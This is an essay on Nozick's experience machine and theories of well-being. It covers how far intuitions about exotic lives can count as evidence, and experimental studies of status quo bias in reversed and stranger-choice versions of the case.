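# How far intuitions about strange lives can be trusted as evidence about well-being

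## Theories of well-being and the unusual lives used to test them

The experience machine is a thought experiment about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it. In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. The user seems to herself to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next set. While she is inside, she believes it is all real. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay out for their sake. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

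Nozick gave three reasons against plugging into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent a long time in the machine's tank is brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines its user to a man-made world, with no contact with any deeper reality. He then imagined further machines that would supply what the first lacked. A "transformation machine" turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and a "result machine" produces in the world whatever results she would have produced. Nozick expected people to remain dissatisfied even with these, and he suggested that they want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

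Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989, in *The Examined Life*. Friendly beings from another galaxy now run the machines, the user forgets having entered, and an optional random device can add uncertainty. The breaks every two years are gone. (In 1974 he asked about plugging in for life, in two-year blocks, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the offer as a stay of two years.) Nozick also sharpened the question, asking whether life on the machine would be the best life there is, or tie for best, as it should if nothing matters except how a life feels from the inside. He added a companion case with no technology in it. Few parents would wish for their child a life of great satisfaction that rested on deceptions the child never detected: critics who praise his art and snicker behind his back, a mate with secret affairs, children who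 only pretend to love him.

Most readers refuse the experience machine. In one survey 84 per cent refused, and in another, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 per cent did. For decades philosophers treated this reaction as close to proof against hedonism, the view that pleasure is all that makes a life go well. Dan Weijers, a philosopher who later ran experiments on the case, listed twenty-eight scholars who had written that the machine refutes hedonism, and he did not claim the list was complete.

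### What well-being is

The refusal bears on theories of well-being only if it is a judgement about well-being, and people also evaluate lives in several other ways. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood illustrates the difference with Korva, a student who loves meat and has just become convinced that eating it is wrong. In one future she keeps eating it, rarely thinks about the matter and feels good about herself. In the other she gives it up, enjoys her meals less, drifts from her friends and loses some of her health. If the moral case against meat is as strong as the example assumes, the vegetarian life is morally better, but the meat-eating life is still better *for Korva*. "Well-being" (or "welfare") refers to this second kind of goodness.

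A life can also be meaningful, or show excellence at something difficult such as chess, and either can set back the person's own interests. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Many people feel that something is wrong with such a life. A defender of the grass counter can agree, attribute this to a lack of meaning, and still hold that the man is doing well. A defender of the experience machine can reply in the same way. Someone may refuse to plug in because her children need her, or because she finds the tank contemptible, without judging that her life there would go worse for her.

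Theories of well-being are about what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Money and dental visits, for example, are good for people because of what they lead to. Philosophers disagree about which things are good for people in themselves.

### The theories and four unusual lives

*Hedonism* is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad in itself. In Heathwood's formulation, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, and the value of a life is the sum of the values of its pleasures and pains. Hedonism is one of several *mental state theories*, according to which well-being depends only on how experiences feel from the inside. According to another, it is good for a person to believe that they are getting what they want, whether or not the belief is true.

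On a *desire theory*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Her desire is fulfilled when the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she feels satisfied. A woman who wants a faithful husband and wrongly believes that she has one has an unfulfilled desire, however content she feels. An *objective-list theory* holds that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Pleasure may be one of them. The philosopher James Griffin's list, for example, is roughly accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations.

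Four lives show how far these theories can diverge. The simulated life is the one Nozick described. The wireheaded life consists of strong pleasure produced by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without any activity or any experience of a world. In the enhanced life, a person in the real world has an intellect, emotions and a lifespan that far exceed those of any human today. The endlessly blissful life lasts forever and never falls below intense joy. The verdicts in the table follow from the definitions.

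| Life | Hedonism | Other mental state theories | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | As good as a real life that feels the same; better than an ordinary life if it is more pleasant | As good as a real life that feels the same | Poor for someone who wants real friends and achievements; good for someone who wants only the experiences | Poor: enjoyment, but little knowledge, friendship or accomplishment |
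| Wireheaded | Excellent, in proportion to the pleasure | Depends on which mental states count besides pleasure | Poor by most people's present wants; possibly very good by the wants the person has afterwards | Very poor: enjoyment at most |
| Enhanced | Better only if it is more pleasant or less painful | Better only so far as the changes show up in the right experiences | Depends on whether the wants before or after the change count | Better so far as it adds understanding, accomplishment or closer relationships |
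| Endlessly blissful | Better than any finite life, since the sum grows without limit | Very good if bliss is, or brings, the right mental state | Good for as long as the person goes on wanting it | High in enjoyment; otherwise depends on what else the life contains |

The desire theory's column is the least settled, because three of these lives could change what the person wants. Heathwood (2020) illustrates the difficulty in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* with a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city you dislike, among people you don't want to know, in a career that bores you. He also gives you a pill that will make you want all of it, so you end up with far more of your desires fulfilled than if you had stayed at home. Whether the offer is good for you depends on which desires the theory counts.

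One option is to judge every possible life by the desires the person actually has. The Brand-New Life then rates poorly. But this rule strangely implies that the new life would have been worse for you if you decline the offer, yet is better for you than the old one if you accept. The other option, which Heathwood prefers, as Derek Parfit did before him, is to judge each life by the desires the person would have while living it. On this rule the Brand-New Life is better, and so presumably is wireheading, provided the stimulation leaves the person with a strong desire for it and few other desires. Some desire theorists appeal instead to the desires a person would have if she were fully informed and rational. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, doubts that this helps, since a fully informed person could also change her mind about what she wants for its own sake.

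Heathwood says he would turn down the Brand-New Life, although he believes it would be better for him, and he does not think refusing would be irrational. If he is right that these attitudes are consistent, then "I would not plug in" and "life in the machine would go worse for me" are separate claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### How a case counts against a theory

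A verdict, or intuition, is a judgement someone makes about a described case without deriving it from a theory. This independence matters because, as Nozick warned, someone who settles every case by applying hedonism can never discover that hedonism gets a case wrong. He asked readers willing to plug into the experience machine to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse.

The cleanest tests involve two lives that differ in a single respect. Heathwood imagines Giles, who lies in a coma for two days and then dies. In one version he is otherwise perfectly healthy, and in the other he also has a slightly bruised kidney. Giles seems no better off with the sound kidney, which is evidence that health is good only for what it makes possible, not in itself. Another of Heathwood's cases is evidence against objective-list theories. Ira is a happy autistic man who kept up friendships through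 his twenties because people had told him to. He took no pleasure in them, did not want them and got nothing else he wanted from them. Heathwood judges that the friendships did Ira no good, but a theory that includes friendship on its list implies that they did him some.

With the experience machine, the step from verdict to conclusion takes two quite different forms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a deductive version, which runs roughly as follows:

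1. The great majority of reasonable people value contact with reality in addition to pleasure.
2. Therefore contact with reality is good for people in itself.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

Step 3 follows from step 2, but the move from step 1 to step 2 is a problem because it infers a claim about what is worth valuing from a fact about what people value, an "ought" from an "is". Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that someone indifferent to wealth is making a mistake. Adding the premise that whatever most reasonable people value is good for everyone would repair the argument, but the conclusion would then depend on that premise, which a hedonist has no reason to accept.

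In *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, Baber (2008) makes the related complaint that the thought experiment presupposes a desire theory and so cannot support or undermine any account of well-being. This seems right about arguments that begin from what people would choose, but it has less force against those that begin from a direct judgement about how well a life goes. Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, recommends beginning with such a judgement, about two lives that feel exactly the same, one of them spent in a machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, lay out his argument: the real life is higher in welfare; if hedonism is true, it is not; so hedonism is false. The argument is valid, but its first premise is itself a judgement about an unusual life, and a hedonist will ask why anyone should trust it.

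The more serious form of the argument is an inference to the best explanation. People care about contact with reality for its own sake, even when offered bliss in exchange. One possible explanation is that contact with reality is good for people and they can see that it is. Nozick held a view of this kind in 1989. He held that connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it" and that people desire it because it matters, and he denied that the machine is defective merely because it fails to give people what they want. If this is the best explanation available, hedonism is probably false.

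The strength of this kind of argument depends on how well it rules out other explanations for refusing the machine, and there are several. People may prefer whatever state they are already in. They may doubt that the machine would work, although the case stipulates that it does. They may be thinking of their duties to others, or dreading the moment when the electrodes go on. Any of these could lead people to refuse even if hedonism were true. Lin concludes that the case gives some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

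Even a successful inference would not settle which of the other theories is correct. A desire theorist can reverse Nozick's order of explanation and say that contact with reality is good for people because they want it. Fletcher, in *Desire Fulfilment Theory*, says that desire theories are usually thought to escape the objection because they make well-being depend on the world being the way the person wants it to be. But they may not escape it completely. A minority of people do want to plug in, and a desire theory implies that the machine would be good for them, which conflicts with the majority's view that a life in the tank is not good for anybody. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether desire theories avoid the objection so easily, and Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious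 problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories.

### Where the theories come apart

Ordinary lives mostly cannot settle the dispute between theories of well-being, because the theories tend to agree about them. Heathwood observes that most people want and enjoy the goods on objective lists anyway, so objective and subjective theories will usually rank the same lives and policies in the same order. A hedonist can accept most of that ranking too, since friends, interesting work and freedom from illness are also reliable sources of pleasure. To find out which of these goods matters in itself, we have to consider lives that have some of them without the others, and the lives that separate them most are ones that nobody has led.

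Some cases resemble ordinary life. People have known men rather like Ira, and many have discovered a deception that they would have preferred to know about. But these cases only slightly separate things that usually go together, as when a few friendships bring no enjoyment or a marriage is not what it seems. They provide little evidence about lives with pleasure many times stronger than any human being has felt, or lives that never end.

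Verdicts about lives that remote can also contradict one another. Parfit compared fifty years of extremely high quality with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, containing a few small pleasures each day, and he judged the short life better. Heathwood replies with a series of lives that begins with the fifty excellent years. Each later life is twice as long as the one before, with each year about 95 per cent as good, and each seems clearly better than the one before. The series eventually reaches the drab life, which must then be better than the excellent one if "better than" is transitive. If every step keeps the same 95 per cent, the quality of a year falls to a hundredth of its original level after about ninety steps, when the life is some 6 × 10²⁸ years long. Either Parfit's verdict is wrong, or one of the verdicts along the way is, or "better than" is not transitive.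 Nobody who considers the series knows what it would be like to live the later lives.

A judgment about a life supports one theory of well-being over another only to the extent that people would be more likely to make it if the first theory were true. There is some reason to think people would notice a real difference in well-being when a case involves a few friendships or two days in a coma. But when it involves a wireheaded brain or a mind far beyond the human range, it is unclear whether their reactions depend on the value of the life at all.

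## Whether verdicts lose reliability as cases grow strange

Doubts about verdicts on strange lives usually start from cases where we can explain why intuitions are reliable or unreliable. A chess grandmaster's immediate feeling that White is better is usually right, while a beginner's feeling about the same position is worth very little. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, a post about the use of intuitions in philosophy, attributes the difference to feedback, since the grandmaster has analysed many positions and learned from wins and losses which impressions to trust. Intuition is a poor guide to quantum physics. Superposition, in which a particle is in a combination of several states at once, is deeply counterintuitive, but this is a weak objection to quantum mechanics because our intuitions about physics developed around medium-sized objects.

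Applied to well-being, the same reasoning gives the following argument:

1. People judge a kind of case reliably only where feedback on cases of that kind has corrected their judgement.
2. Nobody has had feedback on exotic lives, meaning lives so far from ordinary ones that no judge has lived one or known anyone who has.
3. A verdict deserves weight only to the extent that the people who give it are reliable about such cases.
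4. Therefore verdicts on exotic lives deserve little weight.

### Testing the feedback argument

Chess shows that feedback can make judgement reliable, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that only feedback can. The philosopher Herman Cappelen gives a simple counterexample in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but anyone can see that one could be small, sick or frightening. If a room holds two pink elephants, a grey one and an orange one, and seven more orange ones walk in, everybody can work out that eight are now orange. People can judge an unfamiliar case reliably when the abilities they use work there as they do in familiar cases.

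Many philosophers also hold that verdicts on imaginary cases don't depend on past experience at all. Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, defends the view that such verdicts, if they are justified at all, are justified a priori (independently of experience). She observes that someone who reached a verdict by generalising from similar past cases, or by taking another person's word for it, would not really be doing the thought experiment. If she is right, lack of feedback is not in itself a reason to distrust these verdicts. But her view doesn't supply a reason to trust them, and she concedes that nobody has a good explanation of what makes them reliable.

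It is not even clear what would count as feedback on well-being. Someone who judges that a deceived husband is badly off never gets a result to check that judgement against, as a chess player does when he loses a game. People do find out how things felt and whether they got what they wanted. A man who expected to love retirement and is miserable within a month can learn from this without a theory of well-being, because his retirement has gone badly on nearly all of them. People can learn from such corrections to recognise lives that are good or bad on every theory. They can't learn whether contact with reality is good in itself, because their experiences would be the same if it were not.

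Judging a life involves working out what it would be like and then deciding how good that is. The feedback argument applies best to the first step, which experience plainly improves. People who have moved abroad or had children know things about those lives that others get wrong. It is much less obvious that experience makes people better at deciding how good a life is.

Roughly by definition, nobody has had feedback on exotic lives, but some of these lives are much closer to ordinary experience than others. Nozick's simulated life feels, by stipulation, like a life a person could lead outside the simulation, and people know something about what it is like to be thoroughly deceived. Little in anyone's experience resembles a mind with several times the human range of emotions, or the ten-thousandth year of unbroken joy. Judgments about common lives can also be unreliable, since outsiders often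 misjudge the lives of disabled people, which millions lead.

### Strange cases as experiments

Philosophers disagree about the use of unrealistic cases throughout moral philosophy. In 2011, Jakob Elster described the dispute as one between "conceivabilists", who accept any conceivable case as a test of a moral principle, and "realists", who accept only realistic ones. One argument for realism is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so it doesn't matter what they imply about ray guns and invented creatures. This has little force against theories of well-being, because they are claims about what is good for a person in any life, and anyone who might be offered an unfamiliar life needs to know what they imply about it. A better argument for realism is that our ability to make moral judgements may not extend to unrealistic cases.

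Conceivabilists can reply that isolating a single factor often requires a strange case. The experience machine, for example, keeps the experiences and changes only their source. Physicists do something similar when they describe a lever with no friction.

The political theorist Keith Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, doubts the comparison with physics. An engineer who knows the principle of the lever can in theory add the friction back and calculate how far a real lever will depart from the ideal one, but nobody can calculate how much a verdict on a fantastic story would change if the missing details were restored.

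Dowding uses a distinction from social science to sort the difficulties with imaginary cases. An experiment has *internal validity* if its result comes from the factor the experimenters varied, and *external validity* if the result also holds outside the laboratory. Suppose researchers show people election leaflets that differ only in the candidate's hair colour, and hair colour slightly changes how many say they would vote for her. The experiment may be internally valid but show nothing about real elections, in which voters have many other things to consider.

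Fantastic cases do badly on both counts, according to Dowding. They leave so much unspecified that nobody can tell which unstated assumption produced a reaction. One of his examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about abortion, in which "people-seeds" drift through the window and take root in the carpet. Readers may differ on whether the plants are people or only like people, and on whether everyone in this world begins that way. If they do, they are judging different cases. Readers of the experience machine case wonder about power cuts, and may keep wondering even when told that the machine works. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave people a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, secretly, using two forms of contraception, with no ill effects. Nearly everyone condemned the act, and when he pressed them for reasons they cited birth defects and psychological damage, which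 the story had ruled out.

How much external validity matters depends on what the verdict is used for. Someone who refuses the machine and concludes that ordinary people should worry more about their illusions is generalizing from a case that can't happen to real ones, where the same factors may combine differently. But someone who wants to know whether a simulated life would be good for her doesn't need to generalize, because she is asking about the strange case itself. An argument against hedonism falls somewhere in between. Hedonism is meant to hold for every life, so one real exception would refute it. Dowding accepts this for a theory that is true or false by definition, like a theorem. But he thinks that if moral theories are more like scientific ones, no single case can be decisive, though a good case can still be a strong reason for scepticism.

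He does not think these problems discredit imaginary cases altogether, and comparisons are more reliable than single verdicts. When the psychologist Joshua Greene surveyed people about a runaway trolley, about four-fifths approved of diverting it to kill one person instead of five, but fewer than a third approved of saving the five in the versions he used for comparison. The gap needs explaining even if people disagree about each version. This supports Lin's advice to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, rather than ask whether to plug in. It also weakens the conceivabilist's case for strangeness, because a comparison can isolate a factor without being fantastic. Nozick's story of the deceived artist and father, for example, does this without a tank that might distract readers.

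### Machery's case against unusual examples

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, a Brains Blog summary of his 2017 book of the same name, the experimental philosopher Edouard Machery starts from a review of two decades of experiments on verdicts about cases. Verdicts on most of the tested cases varied with people's backgrounds or with irrelevant features of the presentation, such as the order of the cases. Each effect was usually small, but several can add up. Machery infers that verdicts on these cases are unreliable and that verdicts on most other philosophical cases probably are too. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know it to be an exception.

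Machery thinks that people are good at telling knowledge from ignorance and right from wrong in normal circumstances, but that philosophical cases have "disturbing properties" that stop these abilities from working. The cases describe unusual situations, separate features that normally occur together, and have superficial content that is hard to disentangle from the content that matters. The experience machine has all three properties. Nobody has seen one, it separates pleasure from achievement and friendship, and its tank and electrodes are repellent whatever one thinks about the value of contact with reality.

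If Machery is right, there is no easy remedy. Philosophers turn to strange cases because rival theories agree about ordinary ones, as theories of well-being mostly do. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) explains that, on Machery's view, the same strangeness makes verdicts about these cases unreliable.

The elephant example was originally an objection to Machery. He replied that the elephants' colour isn't "germane" to the judgement, and Cappelen answered that it is plainly germane to the question of how many elephants are orange, which is still easy. This seems to be a fair point against unusualness as a general source of error, but it does not show that verdicts on endless bliss are reliable. We can count elephants of any colour, whereas we have no comparable reason to think that a person can accurately judge what she would enjoy in a life of ten thousand years.

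Other critics deny that philosophical cases have to be unusual. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* (Hawke and Schoonen 2020) discusses a story about knowledge. Paul's wife, Mary Jones, hasn't come home. A hospital tells him by telephone that it has admitted a patient of that name, so he believes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is someone else, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. Paul's belief is justified and true, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge, so the story, which needs only a telephone call and a common name, counts against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In surveys across 23 countries, between 70 and 90 per cent of participants judged that Paul's belief wasn't knowledge.

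This is good evidence that cases can be both useful and ordinary. Agreement alone would not show that the verdict is correct, since people everywhere could share a mistake, but Hawke and Schoonen assume, as Machery does, that everyday judgements about knowledge are generally accurate. They defend only mundane cases, and they quote Timothy Williamson, who also thinks that we use ordinary abilities to judge imaginary cases, as saying that "far-out" possibilities may call for extra caution. So a critic can reject Machery's general conclusion and still accept it for wireheading.

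*X-Phi within its Proper Bounds* (2024) objects to the structure of Machery's argument, claiming that his premises, once made precise, are either self-defeating or unjustified. Machery has replied to earlier critics that his claim about philosophical cases is a generalisation that allows exceptions, and that it covers cases with the disturbing characteristics. But most of the evidence concerns knowledge, reference and the morality of killing, so it gives a weaker reason to suspect verdicts about exotic lives than experiments on those verdicts would.

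### Predictions, attitudes and how far the doubt spreads

The feedback argument may rule out too much. Nobody gets feedback on whether cruelty is wrong in the way a chess player gets feedback on a gambit. Some philosophers accept this consequence. *Conclusion*, a page of lecture notes on moral psychology, holds that verdicts on particular scenarios cannot establish ethical knowledge unless further argument supports them. That would rule out the verdicts on both the deceived father and the tank as evidence. Hedonism would gain nothing, because people also defend it by appeal to what seems obviously good.

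The argument does not extend this far if it is about picturing lives rather than evaluating them. The life of Heathwood's Ira, who kept up friendships that he neither wanted nor enjoyed, is not especially hard to imagine, since most people have sat through a dinner they didn't want to attend. People may well fail to grasp what a wireheaded life is like, but they can grasp what Ira's was like, so if they misjudge whether the friendships did him any good, it is for some other reason.

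*When do intuitions need to be reliable?* also limits the demand for reliability, by distinguishing two kinds of intuition. Some are predictions about the world or about what the person would think after years of reflection, and it makes sense to ask how accurate they are. Others express how compelling a person finds a principle or a value. The post says it would be odd to dismiss someone's confidence in the law of non-contradiction because she has no experience of worlds with a different logic. Similarly, it considers it a category error to ask for a track record from people who reject the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller and very happy one.

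A refusal to plug into the experience machine could express a prediction or an attitude. "I would be lonely in there" is a prediction, and it is false if the machine works. "I care about having real friends, however it would feel" is an attitude, which no amount of time in the machine could show to be inaccurate. The same person could have both intuitions and may not know which of them moves her.

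But classifying a verdict as an attitude only partly protects it from doubts about reliability. A footnote to *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* concedes that for moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, finding something compelling is a way of detecting such a fact, so reliability matters again. Nozick took this kind of view in 1989, when he held that people desire connection to reality because it matters. Non-realists can treat their attitude as basic, but then it shows only what they value, not that a life in the machine would go badly for someone with different values. A reader disputes the classification in the comments, suggesting that many intuitions of the second kind are about the meanings of words. If so, refusing to call the life in the tank "going well" would show only how English speakers use the phrase.

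Tomasz Herok thinks the whole debate rests on a mistake about what philosophers do. In *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics* (2023), he distinguishes between arguing from a claim that happens to be intuitive and arguing that the claim is true *because* it is intuitive. He accepts that Nozick uses people's first impulse as evidence against *psychological* hedonism, the theory that pleasure is all that motivates us, and that Nozick also argues against hedonism as a theory of value. But he denies that Nozick reasons "it is intuitive that one should not plug in, so one should not plug in." His thesis, *Biting the bullet* (2023), adds that ethicists routinely defend conclusions they admit are counterintuitive, which would be strange if they regarded intuitions as evidence.

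Perhaps this is right about Nozick, who did give reasons. But however philosophers use a case, a reader still has to decide whether to believe that the life in the tank is worse, and if the reasons given are themselves claims about strange lives, the same doubts apply to them. Anyone who infers the value of reality from people's refusals is also using their reactions as data, and so can't adopt Herok's defence. Cases can also serve purposes other than refuting a theory. Cohnitz and Häggqvist, in *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates*, distinguish counterexamples from illustrations, which only make a theory's content vivid, and from puzzles, which prompt an investigation without any claim to know the answer. The experience machine could therefore be an excellent puzzle even if it is useless as a counterexample.

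### How much a verdict weighs

"Reliable" and "unreliable" are too crude for deciding how far a verdict should change anyone's mind. Herok quotes a definition by Nevin Climenhaga on which something is evidence for a theory if it raises the theory's probability, given what we already know. A verdict could meet this condition and still hardly matter. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much it matters:

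likelihood ratio = P(verdict, if the theory is true) ÷ P(verdict, if the theory is false)

Multiplying the theory's old odds by the ratio gives its new odds. If the theory has a probability of 0.5, its odds are 1 to 1. A verdict with a ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the theory is that contact with reality is good for people in itself, and the verdict is one randomly chosen person's refusal of the experience machine. Suppose also that if the theory is true, 84 per cent of people refuse, a figure borrowed from the survey mentioned earlier. If the theory is false, some people still refuse through bias alone, and how strongly the refusal supports the theory depends on how many do.

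| Would refuse through bias alone | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Probability that reality matters, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 1.2 | about 0.55 |
| 42% | 2 | about 0.67 |
| 21% | 4 | 0.8 |

The share of people who refuse if reality matters is the same in every row, so a survey that reports only this share doesn't establish how much weight the verdict deserves as evidence. As a life becomes harder to picture, the verdict depends more on dread, habit or the wording of the question, which affect people in the same way whichever theory is true. The ratio therefore moves towards 1, at which point the verdict is no evidence for or against hedonism.

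A bias towards refusing also makes an acceptance more informative than a refusal. If bias alone would lead 70 per cent to refuse, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 16 to 30, or about 0.53, and lowers the probability that reality matters from 0.5 to about 0.35. A refusal raises it only to 0.55.

We can multiply the ratios from different people's refusals only if, once we suppose the theory true or suppose it false, learning that one person refuses doesn't change how likely the next person is to refuse. If that condition holds, ten refusals with a ratio of 1.2 each multiply to about 6.2, enough to raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.86, and a hundred would put the matter beyond reasonable doubt. The condition fails when people share a bias. In an extreme case, everyone answers alike. Suppose there is an 84 per cent chance that they all refuse if reality matters, and a 70 per cent chance that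 they all have the bias and refuse if it doesn't. One refusal has a ratio of 1.2, as before. After hearing it, we already know what the other 999 people in a sample of a thousand will say, so their answers leave the ratio at 1.2.

Even partly shared errors limit how much accuracy is gained by asking more people. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand judgements is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Polling more people of the same kind makes the percentage more precise but doesn't show what produced it. It would be more useful to change the case so that the suspected bias pushes people towards the experience machine. If most of them still chose reality, that bias could not explain their choice.

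## Status quo bias and framing in experiments on the experience machine

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the present state of things. In Nozick's case the present state is a real life, so someone with this bias will tend to refuse the experience machine whether or not reality is good for her. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed checking for the bias by reversing the case and asking people whether they would get off a machine they were already connected to. The choice between pleasure and reality stays roughly the same, as Lorenzo Buscicchi explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the machine. So a person who refuses to plug in because she values reality should be willing to unplug, even if she would lose some pleasure. If most people would rather stay where they are in both cases, attachment to the present state explains their answers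 better than a preference for reality does.

Psychologists had already found this attachment in ordinary choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. Random allocation should have left about half of them with the item they liked less, but only about a tenth swapped. In another study, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination marked as their own, and only 6 per cent wanted the other group's. Weijers allows that such results may have other explanations, but he thinks the evidence as a whole is strong. He holds that people give a possible gain about half as much weight as an equal loss of something they already have. Since plugging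 in means giving up everything familiar, the machine's pleasures would have to be far greater than those of real life before anyone would choose to plug in.

### De Brigard's reversed cases

For his paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard gave undergraduates reversed cases, in which you are already connected to the experience machine. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had no previous exposure to philosophy. In his story, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain is in an experience machine, that your life so far has been a computer program, and that the operators connected you by mistake in place of someone else. You can stay connected and have your memory of the conversation erased, or you can go back to your real life.

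The versions of the story differed in what students learned about that real life. Each group had 24 students, according to Weijers's conference talk *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

| What students learned about their real life | Stayed in the machine | Returned to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life they have experienced | 59% | 41% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
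| They are multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Accounts of the experiment sometimes leave out most of this. Buscicchi, for example, writes that the share of people choosing reality fell to 13 per cent when they imagined being already connected. That figure comes only from the prison version, in which three of 24 students chose reality, as the notes to Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) confirm. People can prefer a pleasant simulation to a maximum-security prison without any bias, and Nozick asked readers not to compare the machine with a life of torture. When students knew nothing about their life outside the machine, a slight majority chose to return to it.

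The Monaco version is better evidence of bias. Half the students turned down a life that was real and apparently very comfortable. Attachment to a familiar life explains this more easily than hedonism or the view that reality matters. But the students may not have expected Monaco to be more pleasant than the machine. McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces wording in which the man at the door also says that any unpleasantness in their lives so far was only a preface to a greater pleasure. A student who believed him could reasonably have expected to have the best experiences by staying in the machine.

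The two versions without a prison or a fortune also suggest that status quo bias is not the whole explanation. If it were the only reason that 84 per cent of people refuse Nozick's machine, a similar share should have stayed in De Brigard's. Only 46 per cent did, or 59 per cent when students also learned that the life outside was unlike the one they knew. Many chose reality although it was the unfamiliar option. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different groups of students and the reversed story does not specify how pleasant real life would be. The groups were also very small. With 24 people, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true share from about 30 to 70 per cent, so the differences between the Monaco version and these two could easily be chance. The gap between Monaco and the prison is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large only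 about once in ninety experiments, but it mainly shows that people care how pleasant their lives are.

### Choosing for a stranger

When the case is reversed so that people already live in the machine, status quo bias favours staying there, as Rowland (2017) objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Weijers looked for a case in which neither life was the status quo. In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios, and the marketing and philosophy students' answers did not differ significantly. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 preferred reality, which is the source of the 84 per cent figure.

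His preferred scenario concerns a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. He now has to choose one for the rest of his life. Either way, he will forget the choice and believe that he is in reality. Readers also imagine that they have tried a machine themselves and found life in it vastly more enjoyable and varied. They then say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else and assuming that the machines work perfectly.

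This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine. Rowland gives the sample as 82, but no whole number out of 82 comes to that percentage. Weijers mentions 77 respondents in a note to his paper, and 42 out of 77 does fit. With either sample size, the result is too close to half to establish that most such students favour the machine, but it is far above the 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's offer. In his 2018 talk, Weijers puts the whole shift at 40 percentage points and divides it among three changes.

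| Change of wording | Shift towards the machine |
|---|---|
| The choice is still the reader's own, but with fewer irrelevant factors in the story | 16 points |
| The choice is for a stranger | 12 points |
| The stranger has already spent half his life in a machine | 12 points |

Only the last change deals directly with the status quo, so on these figures less than a third of the shift comes from making both lives equally familiar, and even that part is uncertain. In a trial version that Weijers ran in 2011, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had lived half his life in one, and 45 of 93 chose it for a Boris who had not. That is also a gap of 12 points, and chance would produce one at least as large, in the same direction, about one time in twenty. Besides balancing the two lives, the added history gives readers direct evidence that Boris enjoys himself in the machine and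 not outside it, which might sway them even if they had no status quo bias.

Asking people about a stranger instead of themselves is meant to help them reason better, since they are less attached to his life, but they also know less about him. A woman who refuses the machine because she wants a real marriage does not know whether Boris wants one, so pleasure may seem the safest guess about what would be good for him. On a desire theory, she could be right both times. The 12-point difference could therefore come from bias in people's answers about themselves or from ignorance in their answers about Boris.

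Rowland also suggests that the results as a whole may arise because many people believe contact with reality is good for a person but pleasure matters more. They would choose the machine for Boris because so much pleasure is at stake, and would leave De Brigard's machine more readily for Monaco than for a prison. Their answers would then reflect how they weigh the two goods, and would not be evidence that pleasure is the only one. In Rowland's own survey, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris when both lives were equally pleasant, which fits this explanation.

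### Lost relationships

In *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's groups were small, that De Brigard gave little information about his procedure, and that all his subjects were students. Weijers's survey met the first two objections with larger groups and a fuller description of his procedure. Smith's own results partly answer the third. He put a reversed case to people of many kinds in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent of the De Brigard students who read the most similar version. Weijers suggests that most of the difference arose because Smith put more emphasis on having to start a new life.

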